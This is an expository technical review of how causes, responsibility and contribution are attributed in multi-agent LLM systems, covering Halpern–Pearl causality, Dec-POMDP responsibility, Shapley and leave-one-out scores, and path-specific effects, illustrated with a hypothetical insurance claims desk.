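Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) builds such expectations into the definition of a cause by ranking scenarios from more to less normal. A scenario can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, and causes that rest on more normal scenarios rank higher. The managers no longer count as causes, because it would be abnormal for a manager to step in and freeze a small routine claim. The search tools still count, since returning the current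 policy is normal for them.

The clerk's approval is harder to classify, because normality covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. If the clerk approves nearly everything, a refusal is statistically abnormal and the approval looks like part of the background. But the approval looks like a leading cause if the job description requires the clerk to read each draft, because then the clerk should have refused. Someone has to choose between these standards, since the equations don't determine which one applies.

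Some methods for diagnosing failed runs build such a choice into their definitions. In a run where only the first tool is outdated, correcting its output would make the run succeed, so the rule in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* selects that output as the earliest decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures, has a different rule for cases where one agent invents a fact and a verifier that should catch it doesn't. It assigns the failure to the verifier's step, because the run was recoverable until then. On the desk, this rule would select the checker, or the clerk if the clerk is also supposed to catch errors. Two investigators who agree on every causal fact about the run could therefore give different answers because they use different rules.

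Norms can also correct a verdict that seems wrong. Suppose a testing agent sends a fake fraudulent claim whenever it sees that the fraud filter is on. The filter blocks the claim and no money leaves. Under all three versions of the definition, the filter caused this good result, because money would go out if the filter were switched off and the fake claim were still sent. But the testing agent would never have sent the claim with the filter off. A supplier could use such runs to say that its filter had prevented a lot of fraud. Halpern discusses a story with this structure, in which an assassin poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. He excludes the bodyguard's act as a cause by treating poison without antidote as abnormal, since it contradicts the assassin's plan.

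### Agents that act on what they see

Agents that respond to one another create problems that normality doesn't always solve. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study them in a standard mathematical model of several agents acting over time, each with only a partial view of the world. At time t the world is in a state S(t). Each agent i receives an observation O_i(t), updates its information state I_i(t), which is everything it has to go on, and takes an action A_i(t). With U for chance, and a separate rule g and chance term for each variable, this becomes a structural causal model:

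- S(t) = g(S(t − 1), all agents' actions at t − 1, U)
- O_i(t) = g(S(t), U)
- I_i(t) = g(I_i(t − 1), A_i(t − 1), O_i(t), U)
- A_i(t) = g(I_i(t), U)

A counterfactual in this model keeps every chance term as it was in the run, and the probabilities alone aren't enough to work it out. Suppose a checker catches half the errors in each of two agents' drafts. In one possible model, a hidden coin decides whether the checker catches errors from both agents (heads) or neither (tails). In another, the checker catches only the first agent's errors on heads and only the second's on tails. Both models predict a 50% catch rate for each agent. If the checker missed the first agent's error in a run, the coin landed tails, so the checker would also have missed the same error from the second agent under the first model but caught it under the other. In their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues choose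 a class of models that excludes some implausible counterfactuals, but this choice is an assumption about the rules that the data don't establish.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' first objection is to the but-for test, which allows a set of actions to be a cause. Suppose a payment agent sends a wrong payment at 10:00, and its rule is to try again at 10:05 if the payment has not gone out. Changing only the first action would delay the payment by five minutes. To prevent it, the smallest set of actions to change includes both sending the payment at 10:00 and doing nothing at 10:05, so the test counts doing nothing as part of the cause of the payment. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the agent would have faced a different situation at 10:05 if it had not sent the first payment. They count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the changed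 scenario.

The second objection concerns the Halpern–Pearl definition. Suppose a security agent can guard one of two accounts, and an attacking agent sees which one it guards and robs the other. The security agent guards the first account and loses the money in the second. If we hold the attack on the second account fixed, guarding that account would have saved the money, so the definition counts the security agent's choice as an actual cause. But the attacker would have switched accounts. Restricting the definition to normal scenarios doesn't solve this. In the paper's version, which has a bodyguard and a poisoner, it is abnormal for the poisoner to pick the protected drink. Excluding that scenario leaves the death with no cause, though the poisoning obviously caused it.

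Their own definition starts from a but-for cause, a smallest set of actions that, if changed together, would have altered the result. The actual cause consists of the actions in this set based on information that would have been the same in the changed scenario. The rest, based on information that would have been different, are the contingency, the background that the investigator fixes. Under this definition, the payment agent's action at 10:00 is the whole cause of the payment, and the robbery is the whole cause of the loss.

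They first measure responsibility with a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that scores agents instead of events. An agent's score is the largest value of m/k over all the causes it takes part in, where m is the number of that agent's actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. If two separate agents fetched the two outdated policies, each scores 1/2. If one search agent made both calls without using the first result to decide on the second call, it scores 2/2 = 1, the same as the checker and clerk. The tools' low scores therefore depend partly on treating them as separate agents.

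The measure also gives a lower score to an agent with a worse design. The payment agent that would have repeated its mistake at 10:05 scores 1/2, because the contingency includes its inaction at 10:05, but it would score 1 without the second attempt. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this reduction by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency toward k. They also replace the largest value with a weighted average over the causes, so that an agent with many ways of changing the result can score higher than an agent with few.

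They tested these ideas on a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes, using 250 games that one team failed to win. In at least half of the games where that team took twelve actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted as parts of causes at least two actions that the new rule would treat as background. The but-for test did so for at least three. In the worst cases, correcting for the two objections changed the players' responsibility scores by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. In one five-round draw, which had 19 combinations of cause and contingency, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other as the scoring took more of that detail into account. The definitions often disagree in this game, but the results can't establish which is right, because the count of errors assumes the new rule.

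Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the agents' policies and every chance event, but nobody knows these for a commercial language model. A language model's information state is also, strictly speaking, its entire prompt, so changing one word upstream gives every later agent that reads it a different information state, even if the word is irrelevant. Almost all later actions would then end up in the contingency, so an investigator would have to decide which differences count.

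### Searching for causes in code generation

Finding actual causes can take a lot of computation. With 20 other variables, there are over a million possible sets to hold in place. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete under his 2015 version, so no known method is fast for every model. *AUDITA* checks every possibility, but only within the part of the record around an incident. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising combinations of changed actions instead of trying all of them. When there are no equations and the investigator has to rerun the network for each check, even a few hundred checks can be impractical.

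Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *CAM* with agents that write software. They mainly studied MetaGPT, which imitates a software company by giving language models roles such as product manager and passing documents between them. They divided those documents into twelve features, including the statement of requirements, the data structures and the choice of programming language. To avoid loops, they used only the final version of each feature. They then took problems that MetaGPT had solved, had a language model rewrite one or more features to include a plausible mistake, and let the run continue. They counted a combination of features as important if corrupting all of them made the code fail but corrupting only some of them did not.

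Trying every combination of up to five features would take 1,585 runs for each problem. Lyu and colleagues allowed at most 100, and used four rules to choose them:

- Start with single features and move on to larger combinations, skipping any that contain a combination already known to cause failure.
- After a corruption that does no harm, record its *influence set*, the other features whose content changed substantially as a result. Skip combinations of the same size that lie entirely within this set.
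- Try first the combinations that seem likely to influence the most other features.
- After ten attempts in a row without a failure, move on to the next size.

The second rule assumes that if a set of features changed indirectly without breaking the code, corrupting some of them directly won't break it either. This may be wrong, because when an upstream mistake changes several documents, later agents may adjust them to fit one another, while mistakes inserted directly may clash. The search can therefore miss some causes. It still used about 25 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and took 8 to 12 hours for each pairing of a model with a set of problems.

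The scoring also differs from Chockler and Halpern's. Each important combination S adds (1/|S|)² to the score of every feature in it, where |S| is the number of features in S, and the total is averaged over the problems. Each feature in a pair gains 1/4, whereas its degree of responsibility would be 1/2. Squaring gives more weight to features that matter alone, which partly explains why single features account for 81.6% of the total score.

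Lyu and colleagues tested three models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, on four sets of programming problems. The statement of requirements and the data structures ranked among the top five features in all twelve settings. By contrast, only 21.2% of the important combinations that included the programming language consisted of that feature alone. They conclude that failures may come from features that look correct separately but don't fit together, and recommend checking features against one another. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it inserted mistakes into every feature it changed. If the code fails only when two features are both corrupted, either correct feature may have been enough to make it work. Success would then be overdetermined, as failure was with the desk's two outdated policies.

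Random variation is another concern. They set the temperature to zero and report that the rankings were stable over three runs, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that a zero temperature doesn't make agents' results repeatable. A ranking averaged over many problems can still be reliable despite this variation, but the finding that a particular pair of features caused one failure is much less certain.

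The method identifies what successful runs depend on, but a feature can be vital to success without often being the one that goes wrong. A repair experiment tests whether the ranking also helps with failures. Lyu and colleagues took 18 failed problems from each of the twelve settings and added detailed explanations to three features per problem. Choosing the three highest-ranked features repaired 73.6% of the failures, compared with 27.8% for random features, 36.6% for the earliest and 39.4% for the longest. The random choice is a useful baseline because it includes problems that would have succeeded on a second try anyway. But the top features, such as the requirements and the data structures, are also where someone who has understood the problem can most easily write down part of the solution. The large difference therefore shows that these features are good places to intervene, but is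 weaker evidence that they contained the original mistakes.

Other uses of the ranking brought smaller gains. Lyu and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for the design stage and GPT-4o-mini for the rest, which improved results by up to 7.3% in relative terms, raising the share of competition problems solved on the first try from 11.8% to 12.6%. On one of the four sets of problems, GPT-4o-mini did slightly better alone. Removing the four lowest-ranked features shortened the intermediate documents by up to 33.6%, and the share of problems solved rose on the set where the documents shrank most. On the competition problems, removing four features lowered the share solved by 9% to 18% in relative terms, depending on the model.

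## Average contribution over many runs

A manager who is deciding whether to keep paying for the second search tool needs to know how well the desk would do without it over hundreds of claims. The cause of one wrong payment is little help with that. A contribution score is meant to estimate each component's effect over many claims with a single number. There are several ways to calculate the number, and they can lead to different conclusions about which components are worth keeping.

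### A value for every possible team

Contribution scores come from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game consists of a set N of players and a function v that assigns each subset S of N a value v(S), which measures what those players can achieve together. In an agent network, the players are components, and v(S) is the average performance, such as the share of tasks solved, when only the components in S are working.

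On the claims desk, the players are the drafter and the two search tools, while the checker and the clerk stay in place in every run. A run succeeds if a correct decision goes out. If both tools always return current policies, the drafter needs only one of them, so v(S) = 1 when S contains the drafter and at least one tool, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

The leave-one-out score of a component i is v(N) − v(N without i). The desk fails without the drafter, so the drafter scores 1 − 0 = 1. The desk still succeeds after removing either tool alone, so each tool scores 1 − 1 = 0.

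The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different score in 1953. Imagine that the team assembles one component at a time, and credit each component with the rise in value at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Three components can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Component whose arrival makes the desk succeed |
|---|---|
| Drafter, tool 1, tool 2 | Tool 1 |
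| Drafter, tool 2, tool 1 | Tool 2 |
| Tool 1, drafter, tool 2 | Drafter |
| Tool 2, drafter, tool 1 | Drafter |
| Tool 1, tool 2, drafter | Drafter |
| Tool 2, tool 1, drafter | Drafter |

The drafter makes the difference in four of the six orders and each tool in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For n components, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every subset S that does not contain i.

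The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For the first tool, only the subset containing the drafter alone contributes, and its share is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

Shapley proved that his is the only score with four properties, or axioms. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same four to language models:

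- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the value of the full team.
- **Symmetry.** Two components that play the same part in every team get the same score.
- **Dummy.** A component that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If the value is the sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

Leave-one-out has all of these properties except efficiency. If the desk had only one search tool, the drafter and the tool would each have a leave-one-out score of 1, which adds up to 2 even though the desk's value is 1. The Shapley value would give them 1/2 each. Efficiency is essential for dividing a fixed sum, such as a fee that several suppliers share, but an engineer who only wants to know what to change doesn't need it.

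### What each score is good for

Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of switching off one component and changing nothing else. Both tools score zero, so the manager could cancel either one, but not necessarily both, because each scores zero only while the other can replace it. The but-for test had the same problem with the two outdated policies.

The Shapley value shows that the tools are useful in some teams, which the zeros from removing one tool at a time don't show. But a tool's value of 1/6 doesn't predict the effect of any particular removal, since none lowers the desk's performance by a sixth. It is also a poor estimate of a tool's worth as a backup, because the formula gives every team size the same total weight, however often teams of that size occur in practice. If the second tool is down for a random 5% of claims and everything else works, the first tool saves 5% of claims,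 not 17%.

A component can have a positive Shapley value even when the desk would do better without it. Suppose the first tool returns an outdated policy on 10% of claims and the second never does. One outdated policy spoils a draft, so the full desk succeeds on 90% of claims, and removing the first tool would raise this to 100%. The first tool's leave-one-out score is therefore −0.1. Its Shapley value is about 0.12, because it raises success from 0 to 90% in the order where it arrives straight after the drafter, and lowers success by only 10 points in each of two other orders. The manager should remove this tool, whatever share of the credit it would deserve if past earnings were being divided.

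The two scores also differ in how many teams the engineer has to run. Leave-one-out needs n + 1 teams, the full team plus one for each missing component. An exact Shapley value needs all 2ⁿ possible teams. For a network with seven agents, like Allianz's, that means 8 teams or 128, and each has to be run many times because results vary from run to run. Sampling some of the orders reduces the number of runs but adds another source of error.

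Because the Shapley value takes so much computation, some methods with "Shapley" in their description compute leave-one-out instead. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents one such method for training a planning agent and its workers, which all run on the same model. Each worker's credit is the result of the run minus the result with that worker masked out, and the planner's credit is a multiple of the average of its workers' positive credits. If two workers find the same fact and either would have been enough, both get zero credit, and the planner gets none for them either. All the agents also share a separate reward for a correct answer. The trained system averaged 32.6 on four sets of questions, against 30.8 for the best alternative, so leave-one-out may well be a useful training signal. The result isn't evidence for the Shapley value, because the method never calculates it for the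 workers.

### Three choices behind every score

In both calculations, "without the drafter" meant that the drafter was gone. An engineer might instead want to know what a cheaper model or better instructions would do in the same role. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, define a contribution score so that it covers all of these cases. In their definition, a score depends on three choices:

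- The *intervention protocol* is what someone does to the agent.
- The *coalition weights* set how much each combination of other agents counts, when those agents have also undergone the intervention. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the case where every other agent is unchanged.
- The *metric* is what the score measures, such as the share of tasks solved or the number of tokens used.

They compare four protocols:

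- **Removal.** The agent is absent and the others run without it.
- **Imagined removal.** A language model acting as a judge predicts how the team would have done without the agent, and nobody runs the smaller team.
- **Model replacement.** The agent keeps its role, instructions and tools but runs on a different model.
- **Prompt optimisation.** The agent gets new instructions that software has written to improve its results.

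Their scores measure the change the intervention causes, so an agent the team needs gets a negative score when it is removed. The desk's drafter would score −1.

Lu and colleagues tested the protocols on four sets of tasks: PlanCraft (planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft), WorkBench (office work with calendars, email and customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming). Four or five specialist agents worked on each set, all running on GPT-5.4 in the main experiments. The agents communicated in four different layouts, two of which added an orchestrator to assign the work and write the final answer. The researchers computed scores on 100 tasks from each set, then tested whether acting on the scores helped on 200 different tasks. Using different tasks matters because an agent can look useless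 on one sample by luck.

### Removing an agent and imagining it gone

When agents were removed, the orchestrator had the most negative Shapley value in every team that had one, between −0.16 and −0.34. In the two programming teams without an orchestrator, the coder scored −0.62 and −0.64, which is unsurprising because no other agent could edit the solution. A strongly negative score can therefore mean that the agent does difficult work well, or only that the network can't function without an agent in that position. Researchers often assign a value of zero to any team that can't run at all, and Lu and colleagues warn that this confuses the two explanations.

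Model replacement helps separate them. When the researchers switched the orchestrator from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, its scores were between −0.04 and +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but a weaker model could do the job almost as well. An engineer who had seen only the removal scores might have spent the budget on a better model for the orchestrator, with little effect.

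Removing an agent lowered success, on a Shapley-weighted average over teams, in 91% of the combinations of agent, task set and layout. But removing only the agent ranked most dispensable by leave-one-out often helped. On WorkBench, it raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. These findings are compatible because an agent can help on average across teams and still hurt the full team, as with the unreliable search tool, which had a positive Shapley value on a desk that was better off without it. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the first removal lowered success.

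Imagined removal is much cheaper. Averaged over the four layouts, evaluating every combination on PlanCraft cost about $7 with a judge, compared with $264 for running the teams. But the judges' predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because they predicted success where the smaller team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better as a judge than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Asking the judge to follow a rubric, to criticise its own answer or to vote over several attempts didn't reliably help.

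The judges were better at ranking teams than at predicting how often each would succeed. For the programming teams whose agents worked separately, they correctly predicted that a team without the coder would almost always fail. On WorkBench, their rankings had correlations of 0.59 to 0.93 with the real ones, where 1 means the same order. Even repeating the PlanCraft removals produced rankings with correlations of only 0.76 to 0.86 with the original ones, so a perfect match isn't a reasonable standard. But the judges' correlations were close to zero on PlanCraft teams with both an orchestrator and direct links between workers. On BrowseComp-Plus teams without communication, they were about −0.75, which means the judges tended to put the teams in reverse order. An engineer can't tell whether the judges' rankings are accurate for a particular system without running at least some of the smaller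 teams.

Imagined removal was first proposed for debates between agents. In that version, each agent revises its own answer while disregarding what another agent wrote. Lu and colleagues tested an outside judge instead, so their result is stronger evidence against using judges than against the original version.

### Changing an agent instead of removing it

Replacing an agent's model had smaller effects than removing the agent, with a median size of 0.012 instead of 0.026, and 46% of the scores were positive. Earlier work had swapped models in workflows with four fixed components, each running on its old or new model, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions to test. Replacement scores always depend on the substitute. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes in a further test on PlanCraft, and the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it amounted to removing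 the agent. A finding that an agent doesn't depend on its model therefore applies only to the two models compared, and a new comparison is needed if either changes.

Prompt optimisation produced yet another ranking. The coder, which had by far the largest removal score among the programming agents, gained only 0.02 to 0.03 from better instructions. This can happen when an indispensable agent already performs about as well as new instructions can make it. For the other agents, new instructions helped more often than they hurt.

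This matters for a published method that picks agents for prompt optimisation by their Shapley values under removal. Average success was 44.2% when only the agent that this method ranked highest received new instructions. It was 48.0% when the agent was chosen by its leave-one-out score under prompt optimisation itself, and 49.1% when it was chosen by its Shapley value under prompt optimisation. The leave-one-out version used 79% fewer tokens than this Shapley version and 12% fewer than the removal-based method.

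An engineer can compute a score under prompt optimisation only once the improved instructions exist, and the researchers' software wrote them for all the agents together. The score therefore helps the engineer decide which new instructions to install, but does not save the effort of writing them. Installing fewer can still be worthwhile. On LiveCodeBench, changing two of the agents brought success to 69.8%, about the same as the 69.3% from changing all four in the comparison, and the system used 16% fewer tokens.

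### Does the choice of weights matter?

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value ranked agents similarly in most settings. Their average correlation was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on the protocol, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. For removal on BrowseComp-Plus, one run of the analysis over all four layouts cost $1,857 with leave-one-out and $4,165 with Shapley values. The saving was proportionally smaller than the reduction in teams because many of the extra teams in a Shapley calculation are small and cheap to run.

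Some of the agreement came from agents that every team needed. Both scores rank such an agent at the extreme end, which raises the correlation even if they rank the other agents differently. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagreed more seriously when agents were redundant. The WorkBench team had two agents with the same role, handling customer records and email, and the second added nothing once the first was there. Leave-one-out gave most agents in this team scores near zero, while the Shapley value also counted what they contributed to smaller teams. When agents were removed, the correlation between the two methods' rankings was only 0.50 in teams that didn't communicate and 0.10 in teams whose workers all wrote to one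 another.

Yet acting on either ranking led to nearly the same results. The researchers intervened on the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rates. This average was only 0.004 lower with leave-one-out than with Shapley values, and a typical average was 0.38. One possible reason appears in the claims desk example, where both scores rank the drafter as the most necessary component and the two tools as tied for least necessary. A manager who removed the least necessary components first would remove both tools under either ranking, and the desk would stop working. Using Shapley values, which take more computation, wouldn't prevent this. Recalculating the scores after each removal would, because once one tool is gone, the other has a leave-one-out score of 1.

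For most engineering decisions, it seems sensible to start with leave-one-out and test pairs of components that could substitute for each other. The Shapley value is more useful when people want to divide credit or payment and agree that its axioms are fair.

### When the metric changes the ranking

Changing what the score measures can matter far more than changing the weights. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a medical network in which one agent assigns the patient to specialists, the specialists discuss the case, and other agents summarise the discussion and review it for safety. They replaced each agent's model, GPT-5-mini, with Qwen 3.5 (27B) and measured the effect on accuracy on medical examination questions and on performance on medical ethics questions. The ranking of the agents on one measure was almost the reverse of their ranking on the other.

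Replacing the specialists' model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement for any agent. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. The researchers then replaced the model in three agents whose original model seemed to hurt ethics while adding little to accuracy. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so the roles were worth keeping even where a different model did better in them.

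The accuracy results are weak evidence. The test used 100 questions, so a change of 0.01 is one question, and repeating the test could easily reorder agents whose scores differ by so little. The ethics effects are larger and rest on 200 questions. Together, the results support checking each metric separately, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that what helps diagnosis generally harms ethics.

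The same problem could arise on the claims desk. An agent that refuses every unclear claim prevents both wrong and correct payments. Its score would be positive if the metric counted wrong payments avoided, but might be negative if the metric counted correct decisions.

### Influence on the output

Some methods measure how much an agent changes the output, so they don't need to define success. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) runs a network on a typical request and records each agent's output. For each agent in turn, a language model then replaces that output with one that is as different as possible but still a valid response to the agent's input. The network continues from there, and the method compares the new run with the original.

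The score combines two kinds of change. To compare two texts, software turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between the lists. If F is the distance between the two final outputs and A is the distance between the agent's original and replacement outputs, the change in output is:

OC = F − (r × A)

Here r is the share of the agents' turns that had not finished when the replacement was made. If an agent has the second of four turns, r is 3/4. Subtracting r × A is meant to stop an agent from scoring highly just because its replacement was extreme. The second kind of change, WC, is the number of edits needed to turn the original sequence of agents into the new one, so it captures cases where the altered output sends the work to different agents. The score is 0.6 × OC + 0.4 × WC in the main experiments. An agent with several turns keeps its highest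 score.

Giloni and colleagues had no true ranking of influence to test CAIR against, so they built a substitute. They took 230 functions in 30 small networks and ran each function 150 times, trained a statistical model to predict the final output from what each agent had changed, and used Shapley values to rank that model's inputs. CAIR picked the same top agent as this substitute ranking for 76% of requests and matched the complete ranking for 29%. Measures that use only the wiring graph did worse overall, but in simple chains one of them picked the top agent more often than CAIR (48% versus 35%). Every method tended to rank late agents highly in those chains, as we would expect if the last agent to handle a text has the most control over its wording.

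A practical test gave more direct support. In nine networks, the researchers applied filters for toxic language only to the top-ranked half of the agents. Compared with filtering every agent, this cut processing time by 27.7% and lowered the rate of non-toxic outputs by 4.8%. Choosing the agents with the substitute ranking, which had served as the truth in the first test, worked less well and lowered the rate by 11.1%.

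Influence in this sense can differ a lot from contribution to success. If the drafter completely rewords an approval, the text changes a lot but the payment stays the same. Changing the amount from $100 to $1,000 may hardly change the text. The formula also doesn't account for how much the final output would differ if the run were repeated with nothing changed, so part of each score may be random variation. The analysis can also be slow. A run with J turns requires about J(J + 1)/2 model calls, and Giloni and colleagues estimate that 15 requests with 70 turns each would take about a week. They do this work in advance and match each new request to the most similar one already analysed, which takes almost no time.

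### How often a component is used

How often a component runs is a poor measure of its contribution, though it is the easiest figure to get from a log. Suppose the desk has a spelling tool that runs on every claim but never affects a payment, and a flood specialist that runs on only 2% of claims, all of which would go wrong without it. Removing the specialist would lower the success rate by 2 percentage points, even though it runs far less often than the spelling tool.

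Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*. In their network, a trained router chooses among ten experts, which are language models of similar size, and decides their order. The router reads the first 30 tokens of what each expert would write. The researchers compared how much of the router's preference went to each expert with how sensitive the router's choice was to that expert's text. They measured sensitivity as the size of the gradient ‖∇ log P(Eᵢ | x)‖ with respect to the encoded form of expert i's text, where P(Eᵢ | x) is the probability that the router chooses expert i for request x. A large gradient means that a small change in the expert's text would strongly affect whether the router picks it.

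Many frequently chosen experts had low sensitivity, and some rarely chosen ones had high sensitivity. Hiding a high-sensitivity expert also disrupted the router's pattern of choices more than hiding a frequently chosen one did. These results show that the router can choose an expert often for reasons that have little to do with what the expert wrote. They don't show which experts the answers depended on, because the gradient measures only the sensitivity of the router's choice. An expert's output could strongly affect that choice even if another expert would have answered equally well. Testing whether the answers depended on an expert would require removing it and counting correct answers.

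### Hypothetical teams and the run that took place

All the scores based on removal or replacement describe teams other than the one that did the work. Jiang and colleagues object that such teams can't explain an actual run. When an agent is removed, later agents read different messages and write different replies, so the new run may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the original. An agent's contribution also depends on where its text appeared and who used it, and a list of the agents present doesn't include that information.

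Their alternative needs only the trace of the original run. A language model traces each point that earned marks in the final answer back to the earlier statements that supported it and the agents that wrote them. This gives one or more sets of agents that were sufficient for that point. The method discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient set, then divides the credit using the Shapley axioms.

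In one of the paper's examples, agent B finds a piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer from B's original version. The candidate sets are {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The second is redundant, so B and E each get half the credit and C gets nothing.

On the claims desk, suppose the trace shows that the drafter took its figures from the first tool and ignored the second. The only sufficient set is then the drafter with the first tool, so those two score 1/2 each and the second tool scores 0. If the draft had used both policies and either would have been enough, the sufficient sets would be the drafter with tool 1 and the drafter with tool 2. The drafter would again score 2/3 and each tool 1/6. The method can therefore distinguish a tool whose output was used from one whose output was ignored, as the trace did in the case of preemption.

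The objection is right for a single disputed claim, where an average score is a poor guide anyway. But a manager who is thinking of cancelling the second tool needs to know how the team would perform without it, including how later agents would change their behaviour. If the drafter would respond to the missing tool by using the other one more carefully, the score needs to include the effect of that change.

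The alternative also depends on counterfactuals. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing whether one statement supports a later one by checking whether removing the first from the agent's input would make the later one substantially less likely. They usually have a language model judge this, because they consider each link a simple, local judgment. That is easier than predicting how a whole team would perform, so the high error rates of the judges in Lu and colleagues' experiments may not carry over. Errors could still matter, though, and Jiang and colleagues accept that different models draw different graphs of the same run, although they found that the resulting scores were similar. The Shapley step then assigns values to teams that never ran, assuming that a point disappears whenever all its recorded supports do, so a remaining agent that would have found the same fact by itself gets no credit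 for being able to.

One test compares the new scores with exact Shapley values, which come from running every hypothetical team. On 50 medical questions with three agents, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the exact values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. They needed about 14 model calls per question, while the exact calculation needed 96. The agents worked on separate parts of each question without interacting, because the paper's theorem guarantees a match only under such conditions. Removing an agent also disturbs the others least under these conditions, so the test doesn't cover the runs that prompted the objection.

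A second experiment used four workflows in which agents did depend on one another. The researchers inserted false statements into each agent's output, or removed the agent, and measured how far the final mark dropped. The average correlation between the scores and the drop was 0.87 for serious errors, 0.81 for removal and 0.61 for slight errors. The method is therefore a promising way to choose which agents to test first when running every team would cost too much.

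An average contribution score can miss agents that contribute little text but control what happens next. Jiang and colleagues found cases where corrupting a low-scoring agent's output could make the whole workflow fail. The clerk on the claims desk could be such an agent. The clerk adds no facts to the draft, so a score based on the decision's content would be close to zero, but one mistaken refusal by the clerk is enough to stop a correct payment.

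## Effects that travel through links and arrangement

A component can change a payment by changing what someone else does. Suppose the drafting agent proposes $900 on a claim worth $400, and the clerk approves it. If the agent had proposed $1,500, the clerk would have become suspicious, looked up the policy and paid $400. A counterfactual test that compares only outcomes therefore makes the worse proposal seem like an improvement.

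To separate the two influences, we write d for the actual proposal, d′ for the alternative, and A(d) for the clerk's response to d. Y(d, a) is 1 if proposal d and response a lead to a correct payment, and 0 otherwise.

- **Total effect:** Y(d′, A(d′)) − Y(d, A(d)). The proposal changes and the clerk responds to it. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1.
- **Direct effect:** Y(d′, A(d)) − Y(d, A(d)). The proposal changes but the clerk still approves, so $1,500 goes out and the effect is 0.
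- **Effect through the clerk:** Y(d, A(d′)) − Y(d, A(d)). The proposal stays at $900, but the clerk acts as if it were $1,500 and pays $400. The effect is 1.

The last two are path-specific effects, meaning the effects of sending the changed value along chosen paths in the causal graph and the original value along all the others. In software, an engineer can sometimes do this by showing one component an altered copy of a message.

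The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose the clerk refused a wrong draft and would have approved a correct one. The total effect of correcting the draft is 1, because the customer would have received the right payment. The direct effect is 0, because it is measured with the clerk still refusing. The indirect effect, through the clerk, is also 0, because approving the wrong draft would not have helped.

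### Following an effect over several rounds

Agents usually respond to one another many times. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, a clinician can accept or override the recommendation. When a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the aim is to work out how much of that effect would have come from the clinician's behaviour.

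Path-specific effects give odd results here. If a clinician looks only at the patient's condition, and the original treatment still determines that condition, the clinician never sees anything new and the effect through the clinician is always 0. But the other treatment could have changed the patient's condition, and therefore the clinician's later decisions. If the other treatment is allowed to change the condition, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

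Their solution compares three scenarios:

1. The alternative action is in place, and everyone responds to it naturally.
2. The run goes as it actually did.
3. The original action stays in place. The chosen agents do what they would have done in scenario 1, and all other agents do what they did in scenario 2.

The agent-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in scenario 3 minus its value in the actual run. A clinician who never overrides behaves the same way in all three scenarios, so the effect through that clinician is 0, as it should be.

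Estimating this requires a model of the patient and both decision-makers, as well as assumptions about chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that chance acts on each variable independently, and that each variable's values can be ordered so that a higher draw of chance never produces a lower value, whatever the variable's direct causes are. They call the second assumption noise monotonicity. In the earlier example of a checker governed by a hidden coin, it would rule out the model in which the checker catches only one agent's errors on heads and only the other's on tails. Data from ordinary runs can't confirm or refute this assumption. In a simulation where the researchers knew the right answers, choosing the wrong order sometimes made the estimates much worse.

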